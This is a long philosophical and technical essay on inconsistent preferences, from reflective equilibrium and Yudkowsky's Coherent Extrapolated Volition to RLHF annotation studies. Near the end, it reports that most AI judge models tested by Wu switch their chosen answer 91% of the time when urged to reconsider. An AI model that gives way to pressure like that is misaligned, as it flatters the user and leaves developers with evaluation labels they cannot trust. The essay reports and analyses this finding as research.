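Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) proposed a way to correct inconsistent answers about preferences. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Their method estimates how much those answers misweight the stated probabilities and exaggerate losses, removes both distortions, and bases the choice on the corrected answers.

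Infante and his co-authors ask what error people are supposed to be making when they face Allais's problem. These people have just read the probabilities and don't believe any others. They only choose as if they did. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop expected utility theory, at first shared both of their preferences. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, saw that 89 of them made no difference to either choice, and changed his second preference, feeling that he had corrected an error. The three economists don't object to this, but they see no reason to think that his reasoning was the only right way to reflect on the problem. Someone else might reflect and give up the first preference instead.

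### What behavioural economists can say in reply

Hausman replied that, unlike the behavioural economists, he treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, so an economist who finds them distorted can look for better evidence. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, notes that some scholars find purification familiar, and suggests it would help to distinguish procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can notice that someone's attitudes clash without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her, but noticing the clash doesn't tell us which attitude she should give up.

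Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a more modest method that doesn't require a complete hidden ranking. They discard choices people made when something impaired their ability to take in information or act on it. If a person chooses one option over another in all the remaining situations, they count the chosen option as better for her. If her choice varies, the planner has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

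This avoids inventing a preference for Joe, but it doesn't help the cafeteria director choose between cake and fruit. Someone still has to decide what counts as an impairment. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers choosing snacks for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. We could say that hunger impaired their judgement, or that it reminded them how much they enjoy a Mars bar.

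Infante and his co-authors would accept the doctor's calculation if she were frank that she had tidied up the patient's answers because she had to choose something, and did not claim to have found out what he really wanted. Similarly, economists modelling unemployment may need to give everyone a single home address, although some people have two and others none. They can do this without claiming to have discovered where those people really live.

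### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden's own proposal, the opportunity criterion, is that it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might turn out to want, so we don't need to work out what they really prefer. A menu with cake, fruit and soup offers more opportunity than one with only cake and fruit, because it includes everything on the shorter menu plus soup. We can say this without knowing how Joe ranks the three, or whether he ranks them at all.

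Sugden thinks economists have been addressing the wrong audience. A planner who wants to do what is best for Joe needs to know what that is. But if public officials are agents of the citizens, they can be asked to keep citizens' options open. Joe may know that the display affects him and still want the cafeteria to sell him what he asks for.

This answer to the problem of unsettled preferences is attractive, but it leaves many decisions open. It provides no way to rank a menu of cake and fruit against a menu of cake and soup, because neither menu includes everything on the other. It also gives the cafeteria director no basis for deciding what to put at the front, because Joe can buy the same things whatever the arrangement.

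It helps even less with public goods. A shop can sell cake to one customer and fruit to another, but a county can't protect a marsh for one resident and drain it for her neighbour. Somebody has to choose for both, which is why the county ran a survey.

### Preferences that fit a poor life

Even a preference that is stable, consistent and well informed can be a poor guide to what is good for the person. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases in another chapter of the Sen and Williams collection, beginning with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

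Elster called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from learning through experience. Someone who has learned to love city life should still love it after she moves back to her village, whereas an adaptive preference would change again with her circumstances.

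In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) describes meeting women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they knew no other way of life. Later they campaigned for better conditions. Theories of informed preference handle this case well, since the women's wants changed when they learned more.

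Nussbaum's other example is Jayamma, who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men were paid more for lighter work, and only they could be promoted. Jayamma knew this but did not complain, because she thought that was how things were and would always be.

Railton's adviser might even agree with her. He considers what he would want himself to want if he were in Jayamma's actual circumstances, and if protest would only make her lose the job, he might want her to be content. That could be sensible advice for living with an unfair wage, but it isn't a reason to think the wage is good for her. A defender of Railton can ask the adviser to compare Jayamma's life with a life on equal pay. He would almost certainly choose equal pay, so for money at least, the theory gives the right answer.

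The difficulty is greater when circumstances have shaped what a person cares about most. A woman raised to find her purpose in obedience might imagine an independent life in full detail and still not want it. Her preference would pass Brandt's test, which requires only that a desire persist once the person knows the facts.

Nussbaum's solution is a list of capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in politics, that governments should secure for everyone, whether or not people ask for them. Since the list guarantees opportunities, a woman who still prefers a traditional life can choose one. But the list depends on Nussbaum's view of what a good life requires, not on what each person prefers.

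Those who want to keep preferences as the standard need some other way to tell which ones to set aside. The *Introduction* (2006) to a collection of essays from the Royal Institute of Philosophy observes that they must have a standard for how people *ought* to form preferences. The same is true of those who think some goals are valuable whatever people want, if they also want to respect people's choices. Adapting to circumstances can't be a fault in itself. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to prefer wheelchair basketball has adapted too, and few people would say her new preference doesn't count. Jayamma's contentment is suspect because the limits on her life were unjust and other people could have removed them. A survey of the kiln's workers would not reveal either fact, however consistent her answers were.

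## Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated values

The people who judged kidney patients had every relevant fact and still wavered. They could have asked whether their verdicts on particular patients were consistent, and whether they could defend any rule that would produce those verdicts. The philosopher John Rawls turned this ordinary kind of thinking into a method. A person adjusts both her judgements about cases and her general principles until they are consistent with each other, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

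Rawls published an early version of reflective equilibrium in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. It started from the verdicts of competent judges, people who know the facts, reason well and can sympathise with everyone involved. Rawls counted a verdict only if the judge had nothing to gain or fear from it, felt certain of it, and had not derived it from a principle. Competent judges at other times and places also had to agree on similar cases. He then looked for principles that anyone could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. He already allowed that a good principle might persuade the judges to give up a few of their verdicts.

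*A Theory of Justice* (1971) named the method and let a person carry it out alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she starts from considered judgements, which she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing at stake. In *narrow* equilibrium, she finds principles that match these judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In *wide* equilibrium, which Rawls preferred but doubted anyone could reach, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may revise anything.

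Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, stressed the role of background theories, which are a person's other beliefs about such things as human psychology or what hospitals are for. He required these theories to have some support apart from the judgements that the principles are meant to fit. Otherwise the person would be counting the same judgements twice.

### A judgement given up, and a principle given up

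Suppose Nadia sits on a committee that decides who gets a kidney. She thinks a patient who will work forty hours a week after the transplant should come before one who will work twenty. But she also thinks a hospital shouldn't rank patients by how useful they are to other people, since she would never put a surgeon ahead of a cleaner. The only reason she can find to make an exception for working hours is that she admires hard work, and she believes hospitals exist to treat illness, not to reward effort. So she keeps the principle and gives up her judgement about the two patients.

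Nadia has another principle, that the kidney should always go to whoever will gain the most years of life. Then the committee considers a man who would gain eleven years and joined the waiting list last week, and a woman who would gain ten and has waited for eight years. Nadia is sure that the woman should get the kidney. She asks herself whether she is being sentimental, tries out some other principles, and is still sure. This time she gives up the principle and adopts one that lets a long wait outweigh a small difference in years gained.

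Nadia learned nothing new about either pair of patients, whereas in theories of informed preference a person gets more facts and her wants may change in response. Reflective equilibrium also differs in that it can produce a view where there was none. Nadia may never have considered whether patients who look after elderly parents should come first. Her principle about usefulness seems to imply that they shouldn't. She might accept this, or she might decide that the parents' own needs are a separate matter and amend the principle.

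Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares the principles of a narrow equilibrium to a grammar that describes how someone speaks. A grammar covers sentences the speaker has never heard, and she can usually tell at once whether they sound right. If Nadia reacts to the new case with the same immediacy, she probably already had the preference but had not put it into words. If she has no reaction and just applies her principle, she has formed a new preference, which is only as good as the principle and the judgements behind it.

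### Tidy prejudices and multiple end points

Richard Brandt, whose test for rational desires appeared earlier, objected that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial moral beliefs are credible. A landlord who is sure that certain families make bad neighbours could make his prejudices consistent by finding principles that fit them. Defenders of the method reply that this objection applies to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the landlord would have to consider rival principles, evidence about his tenants, and an explanation of how he formed his opinion.

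That would help with many prejudices, but not all. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. If he is confident enough, he may still believe this after reaching reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose conclusions are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. But we can test the creationist's conclusions against fossils. To criticise the belief in random killing in a similar way, we need some moral judgements that we have reason to trust apart from their fit with our other judgements.

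Philosophers disagree about how much initial weight the starting judgements need. Catherine Elgin presumes in their favour, because a set of beliefs can be coherent just because someone has ignored whatever doesn't fit. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jeff McMahan goes further and treats moral intuitions as revisable foundations. Michael DePaul thinks reflection can properly end in a conversion in which a person abandons most of their starting judgements.

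The question matters a great deal for people who have not settled what they want. Ana, the wine buyer, had prices that all followed from a seller's chance remark. They were consistent, so reflection that aimed only at consistency would not have changed them. Nadia can start her reflection from her certainty about the woman who had waited eight years.

Rawls proposed discarding judgements that people make hesitantly, but Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to exclude a judgement from the start. The encyclopedia's example is a man on the far right who feels some attraction to equality but isn't sure what to make of it. Rawls's proposal would exclude the judgements that might change his mind. It would also exclude such judgements from anyone who has only begun to work out what matters to them, so it seems better to include hesitant judgements but give them less weight.

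Reflection may also fail to remove the effects of how cases are worded and ordered. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that both affected professional philosophers' judgements about moral cases, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effects. Philosophers who know about the problem can stop trusting the affected judgements, but knowing that the order of two cases changed their answer doesn't tell them which answer to keep.

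Rawls admitted that even one person might have several possible equilibria, depending on where she starts and how her reflection proceeds. Nadia could have kept her principle about years of life and decided that her sympathy for the woman was a distraction. T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to where the two lines of thought parted and asking which step now looks better. If both still look equally good, he says, then both views are equally justified, and there is nothing especially relativist about saying so. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what she may reasonably believe, but the committee has only one kidney and cannot act on both views.

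### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied much the same idea to the question of what an extremely powerful AI should pursue. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI's first goal should be whatever humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and "had grown up farther together". He drew the connection to Rawls's method in a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he wrote that the task is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species".

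In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is for box B, and anyone who wants to help him should take that into account.

Yudkowsky's next example adds reflection to what has so far been a theory of informed preference. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Fred's judgement about this case gives way to his principle, as Nadia's judgement about working hours did to hers.

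Yudkowsky expected many extrapolations to be much less clear, and defined three ways in which they could go wrong:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small accidents would lead the same person to quite different wishes.

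Muddle is close to what we have called an ill-formed preference. Spread covers a person with several possible equilibria.

The word "coherent" in the name refers to agreement between people. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes converge. Strong, clear wishes would count for more than weak or muddled ones, so a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the extrapolations diverge, the AI should leave our options open and wait for us to decide. If everything is too chaotic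 to extrapolate, it should shut down safely.

These rules take unsettled preferences more seriously than most surveys do, since a survey produces a number even if respondents haven't settled what they want. It is unclear how much the AI could do under these rules. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. Perhaps with enough education they would want the same things, but nobody knows. They are more likely to agree about what to prevent. Yudkowsky points out that a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into them.

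Under Rawls's method, Nadia does her own reflecting and accepts the result at the end, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would predict where people's reflection would lead. Yudkowsky was uneasy about letting people make such predictions for each other. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement should be final, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could reject it. But a judge who found the outcome shocking would have to decide whether humanity had gone wrong or had merely outgrown his views, as we have outgrown many opinions of 1800.

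Yudkowsky accepted that different ways of setting up the extrapolation might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", as long as we ended up in a nice place to live. That is reasonable if all the results are nice, but we would still need some way to tell whether they are.

### Which idealised self?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the essayist Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that a thing is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. He had treated something like this as his best guess about ethics, but came to doubt that any one idealised version has special authority.

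He begins with an imaginary robot whose code includes the line "maximize paperclips". We could make this robot much cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. A human has no such line of code, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles. Idealisation has to turn that tangle into a set of values, so we can't check whether it has preserved the person's values without already knowing what they are.

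Suppose that a certain novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical mistakes. Should an altruist's ideal self have read it? Before reading it, she might call it brainwashing. Afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Carlsmith looks for something that could settle the matter, and finds a difficulty with each candidate:

1. *Facts that don't depend on her attitudes.* We might insist on full information, but information alone won't resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Nor will it settle how far she should trust a simple principle over a strong intuition.
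2. *Her actual attitudes.* We might use whatever method of reflection she now favours. But she may be just as torn about methods as about everything else. And if her present favourite settles the question, she can't be mistaken about it, although people do reconsider a method when it tells them to give up something they cherish.
3. *Her idealised attitudes.* We might use the method her ideal self would choose, but this is circular, because we need a method to find out who that self is. The egoist will approve of reading the novel, and the altruist who never opened it may approve of having left it alone.

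A defender could have her reflect in small steps, approving each one before she takes it. The altruist could then refuse the novel. This would protect her from sudden takeovers and seems a sensible way for a real person to proceed. But a long series of small steps can end almost anywhere, and an early choice between two harmless books might determine which steps she approves later.

The defender may also hope that all reasonable procedures give the same result. Carlsmith allows for this, and for the weaker possibility that the results differ but agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of him wants to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes for him whichever version we choose. This seems right to me, and it limits the problem for the defender. Nobody can run the procedures to see how far they diverge. But in the experiments, people's rankings held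 up much better than their rates of exchange, so I expect idealised selves to agree that herons and flood defences both matter and to disagree about how many herons are worth one house.

Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our hypothetical selves as advisers. We can learn from what they would think, but at some point we have to choose, and by choosing we partly determine what our values are.

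### Options that stay unranked

Even a person with a single, well-defined way of reflecting may find two options that she can't rank however long she thinks. The philosopher Ruth Chang tests for this with a choice of desserts. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and reasons as follows:

1. Neither of them tastes better to me than the other.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the pie without.
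3. The pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. So they are not equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument, and it has the same form as the example in which an extra hundred dollars did not settle the choice between two jobs. None of the usual three relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between the desserts. Chang thinks there is a fourth, which she calls being *on a par*, that holds between things in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in kind. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) gives careers in accounting and skydiving as another hard comparison.

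Parity differs from incommensurability and incomparability. Two values are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures both, but we can often still rank them. Tastiness has no unit, for example, but a large slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Two options are *incomparable* when no comparison between them holds. Chang argues that incomparability can't explain why ordinary hard choices are hard, because people make them rationally and sometimes conclude that they have more reason to choose one option.

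The obvious reply to the argument is that one dessert really is better and the person hasn't worked out which. Chang answers that you are the final authority on how something tastes to you now, so there is no hidden answer for you to miss. This is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, since people are often wrong about how a career will suit them. The philosopher John Broome has defended another reply, that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that these are borderline cases. Chang objects that we could then settle the matter arbitrarily, whereas a hard choice seems to require more than that. I don't find this decisive, because we can also agonise over a borderline case if a lot depends on it.

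Whether parity or vagueness is the right account makes little difference to someone who wants to use people's preferences. On either account, more thought won't produce a ranking, and a survey that forces a choice will record one anyway. But the unranked region has limits. Adding a dollop of cream to one dessert doesn't settle the choice, but replacing the sorbet with a saucer of mud does. An analyst could therefore improve one option until the respondent clearly prefers it, do the same with the other, and report the range in between as undecided.

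Chang thinks that when people's existing reasons don't favour either option, they can settle the choice by committing to one, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits herself to accounting gives herself more reason to be an accountant, rather than discovering that it was better for her all along.

Commitment differs from picking at random and then feeling strongly about the choice, though a critic may equate the two because Ana also stuck to an arbitrary price. Ana thought that $10 was what the wine was worth to her, and would probably drop the figure if she learned that it came from the seller. The accountant can know that her reasons left the matter open and still stand by her choice. Whether someone would stand by a choice knowing how she came to it is therefore a useful test of whether she has committed herself or has merely been influenced. Passing the test doesn't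 make every commitment a good one. On Chang's account, commitment settles only what the other reasons leave open, so being devoted to a saucer of mud could not make it a good dessert.

If Chang is right, a prediction can't fully replace the decision. An AI might correctly forecast that a woman will commit herself to accounting, but until she does, she lacks the reason her commitment would create. Yudkowsky comes close to this view. He thought it unlikely that one grand theory would answer every question about what to care about, and expected that we would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

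### Choices that change the chooser

Reflection can also fail to settle what someone wants because the choice would change the person who is reflecting. L. A. Paul's example is the decision to have a child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) allows that a rational decision can rest on rough values for the possible outcomes, but she argues that you can't give even a rough value to what it will be like for you to have your own child.

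She compares the prospective parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but doesn't know what it is like to see red. She also can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Tasting a strange fruit may be only epistemically transformative, but she thinks having a child is usually both. Other reasons to have a child, such as a wish to pass on your genes, don't settle the choice, because the unknown value of the experience might outweigh them.

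One reply is that you can ask people who have had the experience. Mary could learn from others that most people enjoy seeing red. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can likewise rely on what others tell her about the value of being a parent, even if she can't imagine it. In a passage quoted in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy say that when studies find many parents dissatisfied, people who tell themselves they knew they would be different are merely rationalising. That is a fair warning against ignoring the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is useless, since doctors advise patients every day based on what happened to other people.

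Testimony helps when we can't imagine an experience, but it helps less when the experience would change our preferences. Suppose a woman who values her independence learns from reliable testimony that she would care about it much less as a parent and would be glad of the change. Even with an accurate forecast, she still has to decide whether to judge the change by her current preferences or by those she would acquire.

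Here too, the woman can make a commitment: she can decide to become someone who cares about her child in that way, and take responsibility for the preferences that follow. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul makes the related suggestion that people might choose such a life to discover who they will become. Both answers let the woman decide without pretending to know how it will feel, but neither would let an observer confirm afterwards that she had chosen well. If she has the child and is glad, that is weak evidence that it was the better life for her, because she might have been just as glad with a life without one.

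## Preference labels used to train language models

Companies that train language models ask people for judgements that are much quicker than the reflection Rawls and Paul describe. They pay annotators to read two replies to the same message and click on the one they think is better. Each click is a label, and the usual procedure needs only one label per pair.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to shape a model's behaviour in three steps:

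1. Annotators compare pairs of replies, or score single replies.
2. The company trains a reward model to give every reply a score, so that the replies annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The company adjusts the language model until it produces replies that the reward model scores highly.

Developers don't need preference labels when a computer can check the answer, as in arithmetic. They rely on labels most for questions such as whether a reply is tactful or dangerous, where people are less likely to have settled views.

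### How a click becomes a score

The standard formula for the second step comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

**share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

Two replies with equal scores should each get half the clicks. To get from clicks to scores, we turn the formula round:

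**r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)**

Suppose that 90% of people really prefer reply A. If they all say so, the gap between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose that 30% of the answers are random:

- Considered answers for A: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Random answers for A: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Total for A: 0.78
- Gap: ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27

A still wins despite the random answers. If they were equally common on every question, they would shrink all the gaps without changing the order of the replies. But people probably guess more on some questions than on others, which can change the order. Suppose the 90% preferred A because it was fairer to both sides of a political dispute, and that 80% of people prefer a friendly tone to a blunt one and never guess about it. The gap for tone is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Guessing reduces the gap for fairness from 2.20 to 1.27, so fairness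 counts for less than tone instead of more. A reward model that adds the two together will then score a friendly, unfair reply above a blunt, fair one, although on the true figures about 69% of people would choose the fair one.

### Three groups with the same score

A share of 78% can come from very different groups of people:

| Out of 100 people | Share choosing A | Score gap | Would contradict themselves if asked again |
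|---|---|---|---|
| 78 firmly prefer A and 22 firmly prefer B | 78% | 1.27 | 0% |
| 63 firmly prefer A, 7 firmly prefer B and 30 guess | 78% | 1.27 | 15% |
| All are torn, and each picks A 78% of the time | 78% | 1.27 | 34% |

Read literally, the Bradley-Terry formula describes the last group, because it gives everybody the same score gap and attributes differences between their labels to chance. But a company has reason to treat the groups differently. In the first, it has to choose between two camps or give each camp its own version of the model. In the second, it can ignore the 30 people who were guessing. In the third, it might do best to have the model offer both replies. The company can't tell which group it has from one label per person, but it could with a second label from each.

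### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions of this kind in two public datasets. They argue that before researchers ask how to combine annotators' answers, they should ask whether the answers are preferences at all. They sort answers into four types:

- *Non-attitudes*, which Converse had found in political surveys, tell a developer nothing about the annotator's values.
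- *Constructed preferences* tell a developer something, but depend on what the annotator happened to notice.
- *Measurement artefacts* come from a misread task or a misused scale.
- *Genuine preferences* reflect what the annotator values, though she may not have fully settled them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. Participants scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which they did not see. Before the conversations, they had said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity in a model. Those answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one reply over another, though the task's design may partly explain this.

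Ghafouri's team found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same message, at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They classified the cases like this:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
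| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the team selected them for being contradictory. The team also classified the cases itself, calling a case a non-attitude largely when it could think of no plausible preference about the content. It is therefore not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category.

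Some of the 44 may not reflect a change of mind. Kirk and colleagues report that from the second message of a conversation onwards, participants scored two replies from the same model side by side. A model often gives the same greeting twice, so some participants may have been scoring two identical replies and wondering how they were meant to differ. Others may have scored the same greeting higher when the replies next to it were worse. Either would be a good reason to distrust the slider, without showing that the participant's opinion had changed.

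### Two rates that don't match

Ghafouri and his co-authors also give two hard-to-reconcile figures for how often PRISM participants were inconsistent. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Yet the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs.

The second figure seems to come from a much larger set of pairs. In a check on their methods, the team counted 43,933 pairs that met the same standard of similarity, and 54.9% of those differed by at least 15 points, which is close to the median participant's rate. They don't explain why the main analysis had only 683 pairs.

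The larger set probably doesn't measure inconsistency. PRISM participants began each conversation by scoring up to four models' replies to a single message. Four replies make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations would produce about 48,000 pairs. Since the team matched ratings by the similarity of the users' messages, most of the 43,933 pairs are probably different replies to the same message. Someone who scores a good reply 15 points above a bad one is doing what the researchers asked. The smaller set may have a milder version of the same problem. In 70 of its 136 inconsistent pairs, the messages were identical but the replies differed, though some of those replies may have been nearly the same. So neither percentage is a good estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves.

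### The same request in different words

The second dataset allows a cleaner test. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful it would be for an AI model to answer each of 150 requests, many of them deliberately chosen to be borderline. The scale ran from 0, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example, to 100, with a question about how to traffic children as the example.

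Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven pairs of requests similar enough to compare, and judged three of them equivalent. On the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems.

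The averages were more stable than individual answers. For two of the three equivalent pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less, so the individual differences nearly cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Asking more people would not close that gap, but one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and these two arguably aren't. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like something an engineer would want. Annotators who noticed this may have been responding to a clue about who was asking.

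### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

The most striking claim in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency here, they grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

**inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the annotator's ratings**

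The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The team concludes that inconsistency isn't just random noise, because it is related to how leniently annotators rate.

They then repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, draws from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and draws from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably adds the two comparisons, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would change about 11% of the verdicts rather than 18.7%. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed with any half of the annotators, because the dataset has many borderline requests. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

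Guessing could also explain some of the leniency. Someone who picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average about 50. If an annotator's considered ratings average 70 but she guesses 40% of the time, her overall average falls to (0.6 × 70) + (0.4 × 50), or 62. She will look more lenient even though her standards are the same.

Guessing may not explain all of it, though. The 14 requests in the seven similar pairs had an average rating of about 55. If that is typical, the consistent half averaged about 62 and the inconsistent half about 49. Uniform guessing can't bring an average below 50. But 14 requests are too few to be sure.

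A more serious problem with the inconsistency ratio is that it can be high for someone who never guesses. Suppose Erin and Frank rate ten requests, and the five worst are all about harm to children. They agree on which requests are worse. Erin gives the five worst 100 and the others 0. Frank has a higher bar, so he gives the three worst 100 and the others 0. Erin's ratings within the theme don't vary, so her ratio is 0. Frank's are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, which vary more than a random five of his ratings would, so his ratio is about 1.3. By this measure he is less consistent than chance, even though he applied a clear standard.

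Requests on one theme can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. A company that removed everyone with a high ratio might exclude some people who were guessing, but also people like Frank, and then report that the public is stricter than it is. Ghafouri and his co-authors say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by these measures would produce better reward models.

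### Choices swapped without people noticing

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how attached annotators are to their choices by adapting a method from psychology. In the original experiments, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made.

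Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. The swaps could also have lasting effects. People who had defended the wrong face tended to favour it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the name "morning star" came to refer to Lucifer. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

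However, the software had recorded everyone's real choice before the swap. An ordinary annotation system would do the same and never show the annotator a swapped reply. The 91% is therefore not the share of labels that are wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but say nothing corrupt the training data just as much as people who don't notice, but the swap doesn't change either group's original clicks. The experiment shows that most people were not attached enough to their choice to object when the page misreported it. Even this conclusion depends on people being willing to object, and some may have assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on.

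The explanations suggest that many participants did have reasons. Of the 200 explanations, 69 described the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 42 described the swapped reply, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Unchallenged explanations that referred to something specific therefore matched the original choice 62% of the time.

Wu did not show people the same pairs again, so the study could not establish whether the labels themselves were reliable. The closest evidence is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Researchers had agreed with the same dataset's labels about 63% of the time. In many of these pairs, the two options may have been about equally good.

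Some developers now use AI judges instead of human annotators. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, and nine of them almost always objected when told they had chosen the reply they had rejected. But when the experimenter reported a model's choice correctly and then urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time, so an AI judge that objects to a false report of its choice may still change that choice when urged to.

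### Training on flipped labels

Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs. Reversing 15% of labels has the same effect on the overall shares as making 30% of the answers random, because half of all random answers are right by chance. In the example at the start of this section, that shrank the score gap by 42%. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved for a small reward model when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one when 33% were wrong.

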